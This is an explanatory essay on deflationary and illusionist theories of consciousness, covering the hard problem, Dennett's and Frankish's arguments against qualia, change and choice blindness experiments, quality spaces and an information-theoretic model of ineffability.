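# Deflationary Views of Consciousness and the Explanation of Qualia as Self-Perception

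## The hard problem and the claim that it rests on a mistake

A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to have a toothache or smell coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat, even though a thermostat also registers the temperature around it and reacts. Many philosophers think phenomenal consciousness poses a problem that no ordinary discovery about the brain could solve, and since the mid-1990s they have called it the hard problem.

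Defenders of deflationary views of consciousness hold that the hard problem rests on a mistaken idea of what experience is and needs no answer in its own terms. They think the mistake arises because the brain keeps track of its own activity in a simplified or distorted way, and people take what they find in that picture for a special quality of their experience.

### Qualia and the explanatory gap

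When somebody looks at a ripe tomato, light from it reaches the eye, and the visual system separates the tomato from its background and classifies its colour. The person can then reach for it, call it red, or remember the next day that it was ripe. The red also looks a certain way to that person. No description seems to convey this look to somebody blind from birth. It even seems imaginable that a second person, who calls all the same things red, sees them with the look that cucumbers have for the first. Philosophers call such a felt quality a quale (plural qualia) or a phenomenal property. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Keith Frankish lists the features that people sometimes ascribe to these properties: they are simple, ineffable (words cannot capture them), intrinsic (they do not consist in relations to other things), private, and immediately apprehended.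 Philosophers dispute whether a property must have all of these features to count as a quale, and much of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's attack on qualia depends on this question.

The name "hard problem" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) contrasts it with a group of easy problems, which concern abilities. These include explaining how a system discriminates stimuli and reacts to them, integrates information, focuses attention, deliberately controls its behaviour, and accesses and reports its own internal states, as well as how being awake differs from being asleep. Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two of difficult work, but he called these problems easy because explaining an ability only requires finding a mechanism that performs it. He compares this to explaining genes. A gene is whatever stores and transmits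 hereditary information, so anyone who grants that DNA does this and still asks how DNA can be a gene has misunderstood the word.

Chalmers argues that the corresponding question about experience involves no misunderstanding. Even if neuroscientists had explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports, one could still ask why experience accompanies any of this. He applies the point to the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, according to which a central store makes selected information available to many specialised processes in the brain at once. Chalmers grants that the contents of the workspace may be exactly the contents of experience, but he argues that the theory does not explain why making information widely available should give rise to experience.

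Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, had already called this difficulty the explanatory gap. Once we learn that heat is the motion of molecules, nothing about heat is left to explain, but learning that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) would not explain why pain feels the way it does. Levine concluded only that materialism leaves something unexplained, not that it is false.

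Chalmers's easy list includes access to one's own internal states and the ability to report them. A deflationist thinks that a good enough explanation of these two abilities would also show why there appears to be a hard problem, while Chalmers thinks it would leave the hard problem unsolved.

### Zombies and Mary

Two thought experiments dominate the discussion. A zombie is an atom-for-atom duplicate of a conscious human being that lacks phenomenal consciousness. It walks, talks and complains of toothache exactly as its original does, but there is nothing it is like to be it. MIT's *David Chalmers, ‘The hard problem of consciousness’* (2016) reprints long excerpts from a textbook version of Chalmers's article, in which he grants that there is little reason to think zombies exist. His point is that the idea of a zombie, unlike that of a round square, contains no contradiction. If so, everything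 in physics and neuroscience is compatible with our being zombies, and one can restate the hard problem as the question of why we are not. Chalmers goes further and argues against materialism (or physicalism), the thesis that the world is wholly physical. If a zombie world is possible, then a God who had created every particle and field in our world and put them all in place would still have had to do more work to add consciousness.

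In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, does she learn anything new? *Philosophy by Democracy*, a small poll at a philosophy institute, lists among the possible answers that she learns nothing, that she gains only know-how, and that she grasps an old fact in a new way. Opponents of physicalism say that she learns a new fact, and that the physical facts were therefore not all the facts.

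### Three ways to treat an anomaly

Frankish approaches the dispute by asking how to respond to any phenomenon that seems inexplicable within established science. His example is psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that some people have this power and revise physics, perhaps by positing psychic forces. We could accept that they have it but argue that it works through known forces, such as electromagnetism. Or we could deny that anybody has it and investigate the trick that makes some people seem to have it.

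Each of these has a counterpart in theories of consciousness. Radical realists hold that phenomenal properties are real and that explaining them will require major theoretical innovation. Chalmers, for example, proposes treating experience as a fundamental feature of the world, alongside mass and charge, with its own laws connecting it to physical processes. Conservative realists agree that phenomenal properties are real but expect cognitive science, as it is or with modest extensions, to explain them. Most physicalist theories belong in this group. Illusionists deny that experiences have phenomenal properties and try to explain why they seem to, a task Frankish calls the illusion problem.

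The comparison with psychokinesis is helpful but imperfect in one respect. Nobody denies that a conjuror's audience has visual experiences of a spoon bending, but an illusionist about consciousness cannot rely on experiences in this way. Frankish points out that it would be self-defeating to explain away the phenomenal properties of a sensation by appealing to real phenomenal properties in the introspection of it. The illusionist must therefore define "seeming" in functional terms, as the brain representing its own state in a certain way and the person being disposed to judge and react accordingly.

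Chalmers thinks the approach fails here. A theory that denies experience, he wrote in 1995, "solves" the problem by "ducking the question". He anticipated the reply that biologists once discarded the vital spirit, a force thought to animate living things. Vitalists had posited that spirit to explain what organisms do, so biologists could drop it once they had explained the same things chemically. Chalmers argues that experience is itself one of the things a theory has to explain, rather than something posited to explain something else. Illusionists answer that what needs explaining is the fact that we take ourselves to have phenomenal properties, and much of the later literature is about which of these descriptions of the data is right.

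### Strong and weak illusionism

Many philosophers think that introspection misleads us about consciousness, but don't think it misleads us about whether qualia exist. (Introspection here means whatever processes give a person information about their own current mental states.) Frankish therefore separates two positions. According to weak illusionism, phenomenal properties are real and physical, but wrongly seem ineffable, intrinsic or private. According to strong illusionism, experiences have no phenomenal properties, and introspection merely represents them as having some. The weak view is a form of realism, and Frankish remarks that one could just as well call it weak realism.

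Both camps agree that introspection responds to something in the brain. To describe it without begging the question, Frankish uses the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a non-phenomenal physical property, possibly a very complicated one, that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for instance, is whatever physical property normally triggers the introspective representation of phenomenal redness. The visual state of the person looking at the tomato certainly has this property, which poses no special problem for science. Strong illusionists hold that the state has no phenomenal redness in addition.

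If weak illusionists use "phenomenal property" to mean only a physical property that causes a certain kind of introspective representation, they differ from strong illusionists only in wording. If they mean something more, they have to say what it is, and it has to be something that physical science can still explain. Frankish doubts that anything meets both conditions. His challenge doesn't prove that nothing does, but it shows why the two views are harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest.

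### The explanation in outline

The explanation of qualia as self-perception has a common core, which one can set out as a chain of four steps:

1. A sensory state occurs, such as a visual representation of a tomato.
2. The brain represents that state, or some aspect of it.
3. The representation leaves out or distorts much of the detail.
4. The subject judges, on the strength of the representation, that the state has a special quality.

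On Frankish's account, the visual state of someone looking at the tomato probably encodes where the colour lies in a range of possible colours, the tomato's location relative to the viewer, and the intensity of the stimulus. The state also has a complex chemistry and affects attention, appetite and mood. Introspection bundles all these features together and represents the result as one simple feel. Frankish borrows a comparison from the philosopher Georges Rey, who likens our inner lives to the experience of a child in a dark cinema. The child takes the cartoon creatures on the screen to be real, partly because the child's visual system does not register the individual frames as separate pictures. Even people who come to believe that phenomenal properties are illusory remain strongly disposed to make the same judgments about their experience as before.

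Defenders of the chain disagree about almost every step, including whether the representation at the second step is more like a perception or a thought, whether the monitoring is continuous, and which properties of the sensory state it picks up. The fourth step raises the meta-problem of consciousness, the question of why people think there is a hard problem. According to *Zombie Intuitions*, the answer must not appeal to phenomenal consciousness.

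One can accept the chain without being a strong illusionist. A weak illusionist can accept it as an account of why real phenomenal properties seem more mysterious than they are, and even a dualist can accept much of it. As Frankish notes, opponents of physicalism widely concede that one can explain what people say and believe about their experiences without mentioning nonphysical properties, but still hold that the experiences have them. Much depends on whether introspection, in the third step, omits detail or distorts it. If it only omits detail, as a street map omits hills without implying that the town is flat, then what it does represent may be perfectly accurate, and this poses little threat to realism. Strong illusionism requires introspection to attribute to the sensory state a kind of property that the state does not have.

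### Place, Smart and the headless woman

The main idea is older than the term "hard problem". U. T. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) responded to physiologists such as Charles Sherrington, who could follow the physical events from sunlight to the cortex but could not see how they led to the bright disc that a person sees in the sky. Place attributed this difficulty to what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look to them are describing the literal properties of objects on a sort of internal cinema screen. He called the supposed "phenomenal properties" of such objects "mythological". On his view, a person who reports a green after-image is saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a green patch of light. They are not describing a green object, which physics would have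 no room for, since nothing in front of them or in their brain has turned green.

This removes the green object, but an opponent may reply that the experience still has a felt quality, whatever its owner compares it to. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) answered that to report a yellowish-orange after-image is to say roughly that something is going on which is like what goes on when one really sees an orange. These words are topic-neutral, meaning that they leave open whether the something is a brain process or a ghostly one. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when that someone is a doctor. Smart thought this also explained why nobody can say what properties "raw feels", an older name for qualia, have, since the reports do not mention any. He acknowledged that his answer works only if we can tell that one thing is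 like another without being able to say in what respect, and he was not sure that we can.

David Armstrong then turned to the impression that experience is not physical. In the stage illusion that gave *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) its title, a black cloth covers a woman's head against a black background. Spectators do not see her head, and it seems to them that she has none. Armstrong argued that something similar happens in introspection. We do not perceive our mental processes as brain processes, and so we seem to perceive that they are not physical. We should therefore expect this illusion even if materialism is true. This argument is already close to the last two steps of the chain, but it works better for the negative part of the impression than for the positive part, because failing to notice neurons does not obviously explain why red seems to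 have the particular quality it has.

### How philosophers divide

The best figures on current opinion come from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), a survey of academic philosophers in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 completed it. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

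| Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4; no 29.8; other 7.9 |
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16.4; conceivable but not possible 36.5; metaphysically possible 24.4; other 22.5 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0; dualism 22.0; identity theory 13.3; panpsychism 7.5; eliminativism 4.5; other 22.7 |

"Metaphysically possible" means that such a being could have existed, even if none does. So the most popular answer on zombies is that we can coherently imagine them but that they could not exist. About 1,000 people answered the question about the hard problem, compared with about 1,600 for the one about zombies. Bourget and Chalmers put the hard problem question to a random sixth of their respondents, and the other answers came from people who had volunteered for extra questions, so some selection bias is likely.

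Belief in a hard problem clearly extends well beyond dualists and panpsychists (who hold that consciousness is present throughout nature). In the same survey, 51.9% favoured physicalism about the mind, and a fair number of these physicalists presumably think there is a hard problem too. Almost 30% say there is none, but only 4.5% accept eliminativism, the view that consciousness does not exist, so most philosophers who reject the hard problem seem to believe in consciousness in some sense. This comparison is rough because the survey did not offer illusionism as an answer. Frankish finds the eliminativist label misleading, and a strong illusionist who agrees could easily have chosen functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, or "other".

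## What is denied when qualia are denied

People who deny that there are qualia do not usually mean that nobody tastes coffee or feels pain. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, grants that conscious experience is real and that it has properties. When coffee tastes bitter to somebody rather than sweet, he accepts that some property of what is going on in that person makes the difference. He denies that such properties are special in any of the ways that philosophers have taken qualia to be special. (To "quine" something, according to Dennett's own satirical dictionary, is to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real.)

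### The four properties

In the philosophical tradition Dennett draws on, qualia are supposed to be ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible. A taste that is intrinsic in this sense does not depend even on what the taster then does or believes, and no test of behaviour or physiology can reveal a private one. To bring out the intuition behind this list, Dennett imagines a winery that replaces its tasters with a machine that analyses each sample and prints an expert verdict. Anyone who thinks the machine would still lack something a human taster has, however good its verdicts, believes in the kind of qualia Dennett rejects.

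Dennett thinks the mistake comes earlier than most people would look for it. Someone who hates cauliflower watches a friend enjoy it and supposes that it must taste different to the friend. He considers that thought fairly harmless. The mistake begins with the further thought that one could, at least in principle, remove everything that causes, accompanies or follows the taste and be left with the taste itself.

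Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, restates the denial in terms of the brain. The eye converts light into trains of nerve impulses, and nothing deeper in the brain converts the impulses back into colour, just as a DVD stores a film without having the film's colours on it. If something did convert them back, the brain would have to convert the colour into impulses again before anybody could act on what they saw. This argument works against the inner cinema screen that Place had attacked, but many realists do not believe in such a screen. A physicalist who takes the taste of coffee to be a property of the nerve impulses themselves can accept all of it. Dennett's best argument against that kind of realist is the one about the coffee tasters.

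### Chase and Sanborn

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn are coffee tasters for Maxwell House, where their job is to keep the coffee's flavour constant from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes the same as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards have not changed, but that the coffee tastes different to him, and that he would still love it if it tasted as it used to. He concludes that something must have gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery. The other tasters agree that the coffee has not changed.

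For each man, the taste may have changed, his standard for judging it may have changed, or both may have changed a little. Either man could be wrong about which of these happened. The taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice. Sanborn's standards may have risen without his knowing it, so that he misremembers how the coffee used to taste, much as a childhood desk looks smaller than we remember because our idea of what counts as large has grown.

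Introspection cannot decide between the two hypotheses because each man can only compare the present sip with a memory. His verdict depends both on how the coffee tastes and on how he now remembers and reacts to tastes, and different combinations of the two would produce the same verdict. Dennett gives a sharper version of the point. A person wakes up after surgery to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. The surgeon could have inverted the signals early in the visual system, which would presumably invert the person's colour qualia. Or the surgeon could have left those signals alone and altered the links through which the person compares today's colours with remembered ones. The person would be equally astonished in both cases and could not tell which operation had taken place.

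Outside observers can do better, up to a point. If Chase fails to recognise coffees in a blind tasting with only minutes between sips, his claim about a taste six years ago is worth little. If physiologists find an anomaly early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue, his story gains support. Dennett accepts all this. But he then supposes that surgeons cross Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty to him, and that Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test exactly as he did before. Physiologists discover that the adaptation consists in a change to the way he accesses memories of taste. Two stories fit this discovery:

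- Chase's qualia are still abnormal, and his memories have changed to match them, so he notices nothing odd.
- The comparison with memory takes place before the qualia arise, and the change has given him back his old qualia.

The physiologists may know every step between tongue and speech, but their theory does not identify the step at which the qualia occur. Chase's opinion cannot settle the question, because that opinion is what they set out to check.

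Dennett concludes that qualia, if there are any, are not directly apprehensible. Chase can guess about his own qualia and be wrong, roughly as he can about the temperature of the room. A defender of qualia might reply that a person's reaction to a taste is part of the taste, as Chase's wife does when she tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker talks in the same way when he says that if beer still tasted as it did at the first sip, he would never have gone on drinking it. But if a person's reactions help to make the taste what it is, the taste is no longer intrinsic. So the believer in qualia has to give up either direct apprehension or intrinsicality. Dennett thinks most people have no settled view about which they would give up, and he takes this as a sign that the everyday notion of qualia was always confused.

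### Does "cannot tell" imply "no fact"?

In *The Qualities of Qualia*, De Léon (1997) replies on behalf of the traditional notion that the taste may or may not have changed, even if Chase can never find out which. He argues that direct apprehension concerns the quale a person has now. It does not guarantee that people can compare that quale with one from six years ago, because the comparison relies on memory, which everybody agrees is fallible. He also cites the philosopher William Seager's objection that a test for what we can know is a poor guide to what there is.

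Dennett's own comparisons give some support to this reply. He asks whether Chase is running a fever or only feeling feverish. Chase may have no idea, but there is a fact of the matter, and a thermometer will settle it. Dennett can answer that qualia have no equivalent of a thermometer. If his account of adaptation is right, introspection and a complete physiology together would leave the question open, and there is no other evidence to consult. His argument is therefore better than inferring "there is no fact" from "Chase cannot tell", because it starts from the claim that nobody could tell, even with all the evidence.

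That claim is open to challenge too. De Léon imagines a juggler, Jonas, who juggles 28 balls that differ only in colour. If the comparison with memory came before the qualia, it is unclear which remembered ball each new glimpse would be matched with. The colours might change in mid-air, and Jonas would drop the balls. On this reasoning, the two stories about memory predict different symptoms after all. De Léon admits that Dennett could adjust his story to avoid this result. The comparison could, for instance, assign colours in the same way every time. Still, the example shows that nobody can say what the evidence would leave open until there is a worked-out model of how the brain compares experiences.

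De Léon has a shorter answer to the beer drinker, also from Seager. Years of drinking may cause the taste to change, but a cause of a property is not part of the property. Heating a rail makes it longer, but doesn't make its length a relation between the rail and the fire. This seems right, although it doesn't help Chase find out whether the taste has changed.

Only a modest form of direct apprehension survives. Dennett considered somebody who insists, "I know how it is with me right now", and asked what the point of such knowledge was if nothing followed from it. This is a serious loss for a realist who wants authority over their own inner life, but a realist need not claim that much authority. According to *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997), a believer in qualia can hold that people's judgments about how things seem to them are sometimes mistaken. Shabasson (2024) points out in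 *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that most philosophers separate an experience from the subject's knowledge of it, though he argues that realism is incoherent on each of the four pictures of it he examines. The case of the coffee tasters is a problem for the view that qualia are both fully intrinsic and fully accessible to the person who has them, but much less of one for a physicalist who thinks that the taste is a brain state the taster can be wrong about.

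### How wrong people can be about their own experience

Dennett's tasters are imaginary, but psychologists have tested how well people keep track of what they see and taste. The best-known failure is change blindness. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered version of it until the viewer spotted the difference. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 80. Viewers took about 11 seconds on average to find changes to things of marginal interest in the scene, and about 5 seconds for things of central interest. Without the blank screens, they needed about a second. In a field experiment by Simons and Levin (1998), *Failure to Detect Changes to People During a Real-World Interaction*, a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions. While two men carried a door between them, a different stranger took the first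 one's place and then continued the conversation. Eight of the 15 pedestrians did not notice the change.

Dennett uses change blindness to challenge realists, and Frankish (2016) repeats the argument with approval in *Not Disillusioned*. Suppose that part of a picture keeps changing colour and you fail to notice. Did your phenomenal properties change each time? If you say yes, you admit that they can change without your knowing. If you say that they changed only once you noticed, they start to look like products of your judgments. If you say that you don't know, it is unclear what could settle the matter. The realist described above can say yes, but must then give up an authority over their own experience that Chase's case had already put in doubt. Viewers may also experience both versions of the picture in full and only fail to compare them. Change blindness would then be a fact about comparison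 and memory, and would provide little evidence about how much people experience at any one moment.

Choice blindness concerns the reasons people give for their choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted anyone who later claimed to have suspected something. When they missed a swap, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not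 have.

A later experiment by the same group closely resembles the case of the coffee tasters. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked 180 supermarket shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, secretly switched the samples, and had the shoppers try their supposed favourite again and explain their choice. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. If people can miss a switch immediately after choosing, Chase's confidence about the last six years deserves little weight.

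People may also err by reporting less than they saw. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness*, studied people who overlook an unexpected object because they are busy with another task. Many who said they had noticed nothing could still answer questions about the object's position, colour or shape better than chance. The researchers suggest that people are cautious about saying they saw something, so yes-or-no questions may exaggerate how much people miss. The experiment does not rule out the possibility that the information behind these answers was unconscious.

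None of these results shows that there are no felt qualities. A shopper who defends the wrong jam is mistaken about which jam they preferred, and probably about why, but the jam in their mouth may taste exactly as they think it does. Frankish distinguishes illusionism, a view about the nature of experience, from the view that visual experience is much less stable and detailed than people suppose, and he notes that one could accept either without the other. He claims only that change blindness lends illusionism some support, by making it more credible that people can be under an illusion about their own consciousness.

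Dennett also discusses patients with brain damage. One could sort and match colours without error but could not name them, and was unaware of the problem. Another complained that colours had become "drained out". Dennett found that philosophers disagreed, sometimes fiercely, about which patients' qualia had changed. De Léon answers that intuitions formed on normal experience need not cover pathological cases, just as shoppers' usual behaviour on a Monday doesn't tell us what they will do when the store is on fire. This is a fair defence of the everyday notion, but it leaves believers in qualia with nothing to say about the patients.

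### Diet qualia

Many physicalists accept much of what Dennett says but think it does not apply to them, because they never believed in the four properties. By "qualia" they mean only the way experiences feel. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, for example, defined qualia as the qualitative or phenomenal features in virtue of which experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asked what "phenomenal" added. The physiological features of a visual state do not count as phenomenal, apparently because we cannot detect them by introspection. But some of his visual states also tend to make him think about going to bed, and he can easily detect that feature by introspection. If it does not count as phenomenal either, he suspected that using the word reintroduced the four properties.

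Frankish (2007), in *Qualia: The real thing*, a short blog post, turned this suspicion into a dilemma, which Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, then defended at length. He distinguishes three notions:

- *Classic qualia* are intrinsic, ineffable and private.
- *Diet qualia* are the subjective feel of experience, whether or not it has those features.
- *Zero qualia* are whatever properties of an experience lead its owner to judge that it has classic qualia.

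Zero qualia pose no problem for physicalism, and they are the same thing as the quasi-phenomenal properties of Frankish's later work. Diet qualia have to be something more, because it seems that an experience could dispose its owner to judge that it has intrinsic, ineffable and private properties without being like anything to undergo. The missing element is presumably a subjective feel, but Frankish says he cannot see what a feel is if it is not something intrinsic, ineffable and private. A physicalist may reply that diet qualia merely *seem* to have these features. If "seem" means that they dispose us to judge that they have them, they are zero qualia again. If it means something more, Frankish asks again what the extra element is.

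Frankish later relied on this dilemma when he challenged weak illusionists to name a remainder or become strong illusionists. A reader of the blog post tried to find a remainder by imagining a drug that makes people in danger insist that they are experiencing red, although the usual cause of such judgments is absent. The reader argued that we would say the drug causes an error, so normal cases must have something that the drugged ones lack. Frankish agreed that one might want to distinguish the two cases, but he would not describe the difference as the presence of subjective redness. His answer is consistent, though a realist could fairly say that it assumes what is in dispute.

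The dilemma assumes that a concept with no informative definition has no content of its own. This is doubtful as a general rule, because people used samples to identify water and talk about it sensibly long before anyone could say what it was.

### Definition by example

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who has long argued that introspection is unreliable, thinks that consciousness can be picked out in the same way. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel (2016) begins with cases that hardly anyone would contest, such as the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, an image of the Eiffel Tower, the tune of "Happy Birthday" in your head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. He then lists things you do not experience, such as the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fats in your gut, and your standing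 readiness to answer "twenty-four" if asked for six times four. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that everything on the first list has and nothing on the second does.

Schwitzgebel's definition does not require experiences to be simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private or immediately apprehended, and he guesses that none of these dubious features holds of all experiences. He does assume that ordinary people have a single obvious concept that fits his examples, and that the examples are not a hodgepodge. He also wants the definition to leave room for wonder, so that one can ask whether a snail is conscious, and he thinks zero qualia fail this test. A snail presumably makes no judgments about its experience, so if "conscious" meant "disposed to make such judgments", the definition alone would rule out snail consciousness.

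In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish welcomes Schwitzgebel's definition and agrees that it picks out a real and important kind of mental state, but he denies that it meets his challenge. He had asked for a notion of the phenomenal that illusionists must reject and physicalists can keep, and he thinks this one is so innocent that an illusionist can accept it. The common feature of the examples might turn out to be that they have properties that dispose us to judge them phenomenal. Schwitzgebel denies that this is what the word *means*, but he allows that inquiry might reveal all sorts of functional features that the examples share.

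Still, Frankish concedes a good deal. If Schwitzgebel's kind exists, then consciousness exists in an ordinary sense, and he says both sides can take it as the thing to be explained. A weak illusionist who wanted only this has no reason to feel refuted. The remaining disagreement is about whether calling the cases on the list "phenomenal" attributes anything further to them.

### Qualia quietism

Perhaps the word "phenomenal" attributes nothing clear enough to argue about. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) complains that philosophers explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "qualitative" by "what-it's-like", and so on in a circle of technical terms. Realists can try to escape the circle by pointing to their own experience and saying "properties like that". Illusionists cannot, because they hold that there are no such properties to point to. So when Frankish says that experiences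 misleadingly seem to have phenomenal properties, Mandik asks what exactly they seem to have.

Mandik also doubts that "illusion" is the right word. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure look unequal to almost everyone, but people who reflect on their experience of an expanse of green do not normally find that it seems to break the laws of nature. He suspects that such thoughts occur mainly to people with some training in philosophy, which would make them odd beliefs rather than an illusion. He recommends *qualia quietism*, the view that the terms have too little content for either affirming or denying that qualia exist to be informative. In 2016 he aimed the charge of circularity mainly at illusionists. According to Closer to Truth's *Mandik's Qualia Quietism*, he argued in 2025 that it is also a reason for everyone to drop the terms.

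Frankish replies that people learn the concept through familiar exercises, such as attending to how coffee smells, wondering where the colour of an after-image is, or asking whether others see the same red. Children invent some of these exercises for themselves. He thinks the resulting concept has enough content to be worth denying, though it may not be coherent. He also thinks it does not matter that the illusion takes some preparation, since people also need some grasp of probability before they can fall for a puzzle about it.

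Quietism is least convincing against Dennett, who specified the four properties he was denying. It is more convincing against the later dispute over diet qualia, in which neither side can say precisely what it affirms or denies. Schwitzgebel's examples offer a way out of Mandik's circle of synonyms. But Mandik accepts talk of conscious experience in a functional sense, so he could accept every example and still ask what "phenomenal" adds. Psychologists can investigate the separate question of whether people without philosophical training find anything puzzling in their experience by asking them.

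## Why sensory qualities seem simple and indescribable

Most people can easily tell red from green, but they can say little about how red looks, except that it is a bit like orange or that it is the color of tomatoes. Realists may take this as evidence that the look of red is a simple quality that words cannot capture. Deflationists look for the explanation in the first stage of the chain, where a sensory state occurs and the parts of the brain that handle speech, memory and reasoning receive only some of the information in it. If the information they receive has no inner detail to describe, the state will seem simple and indescribable whether or not it is.

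### Quality spaces

Psychologists can map how colours look to someone without asking for a description. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) explains the usual procedure. Participants rate how similar two samples look, or pick the odd one out of three, until the researcher has a similarity figure for every pair. A statistical method then arranges the samples as points in a "quality space" with as few dimensions as possible, so that samples that look alike lie close together. The quality space for colour has three dimensions (hue, brightness and saturation), and sounds and smells have their own spaces. Only the distances between points matter, so rotating or mirroring the whole arrangement would fit the judgments equally well.

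In *Sensory Qualities* (1993), the philosopher Austen Clark argued that a colour's place in such a space is enough to identify it. Orange lies between red and yellow, and one can specify a particular orange by listing the shades it matches. Two shades that look the same side by side can still have different places if a third shade matches only one of them.

The philosopher David Rosenthal similarly proposes that the quality of a sensory state is the property that enables a creature to tell one stimulus from another, and that its position relative to the creature's other qualities determines which quality it is. Because people can also discriminate stimuli they are not aware of seeing, Rosenthal thinks that unconscious states have these qualities too. He thinks a state becomes conscious only when a higher-order state represents it.

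Neuroscientists can also look for quality spaces in brain activity. They can work out which colour a person is viewing from activity in either V1, the first area of the cortex to receive visual signals, or V4, a later area. But according to Fleming and Shea, only V4 activity reflects the colour quality space, meaning that colours that look similar produce similar activity there. This suggests that V4, but not V1, contributes to conscious colour experience.

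There may still be more to how a colour looks than its place among other colours. Structuralists about consciousness hold that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the kind of experience it is, but Fleming and Shea point out that quality spaces could exist even if structuralism were false. They also discuss a view they attribute to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, that what it is like to see red consists in experiencing how red resembles and differs from other colours. On this view, if one kind of flash were all that a creature could ever see, the flash would not look red, blue or any other colour to it. The deflationary explanation of ineffability depends on a much weaker claim, that the systems responsible for speech and reasoning have access to the relations between colours and to little else.

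### How information gets lost

Chalmers gave an early explanation of this kind in *Consciousness and Cognition*, an unpublished paper from 1990. The eye has three kinds of cone cell, each of which responds to a broad range of wavelengths. Different mixtures of light can affect the cones in the same way, and the difference between those mixtures is then lost. Later stages recode the cone signals as positions on three scales (red–green, yellow–blue and light–dark). The systems that produce speech have no access to the original wavelengths or to the neurons that carried the signal. A person can therefore tell two patches apart, but can only describe the difference by saying that one is red and the other green.

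Chalmers added that qualities seem stranger the more recoding they involve. The visual system preserves shape well, and people find shape less mysterious than colour or taste. This supports his explanation, which accounts for why some qualities seem more mysterious than others as well as why they seem mysterious at all. But he gave no measure of recoding or strangeness, and shape may seem less mysterious simply because we can also feel it with our hands.

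Chalmers did not mean to dissolve the hard problem. He later called parts of the paper unsatisfactory and revised the account in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, compares qualia to gensyms, a kind of symbol in the programming language Lisp. In *Good and Real* (2006), he explains that a Lisp program can find no parts or properties in a gensym, and may be able to check only whether two variables point to the same one. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016*, he thinks the brain may treat sensations similarly. The system that records and replays mental events would register that two sensations differ but have no information about their internal structure or how the brain computed them.

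On Drescher's account, red is indescribable because the person who sees it lacks access to how the brain produces the sensation. A scientist with the right instruments could in principle find out more about the sensation than the person who has it. This reverses a traditional explanation, in which philosophers have often connected the ineffability of qualia with privileged access, the idea that people can observe their own minds in a way that nobody else can.

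However, two bare gensyms can only be the same or different, so red would be no closer to orange than to blue. One possibility, raised in the notes of the conversation with Drescher, is that the symbols also carry information about the distances between colours. The recording system would then have a quality space and nothing more. A person would know that orange is closer to red than to blue, but still be unable to say what any of the three is like in itself.

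### Measuring the loss

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, turn the idea of lost information into a mathematical model. They define the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount that some later stage, such as a verbal report, fails to preserve. The standard measure of information is Shannon entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, that one would need in order to find out which state a system is in:

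H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here S is the experience, p(s) is the probability of each particular experience s, and H(S) is its richness. If M is the message in which someone reports the experience, its ineffability is

H(S|M) = H(S) − I(S;M)

where I(S;M) is the information that the experience and the message share. Suppose, for example, that a person can have 256 equally likely colour experiences and knows eight colour words, each of which covers 32 of them. The richness is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Once the person has used a word, 32 possibilities remain, so the ineffability is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The word has communicated the other 3.

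In the model, the loss occurs in working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while it is used. Brain activity at any moment is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron, and over time the point traces a path. Some patterns of activity, called attractors, are stable, so nearby paths move towards them and stay there for a while. Ji and colleagues assume, in line with global workspace theory, that speech and long-term memory receive only the attractor A in which a path X ends.

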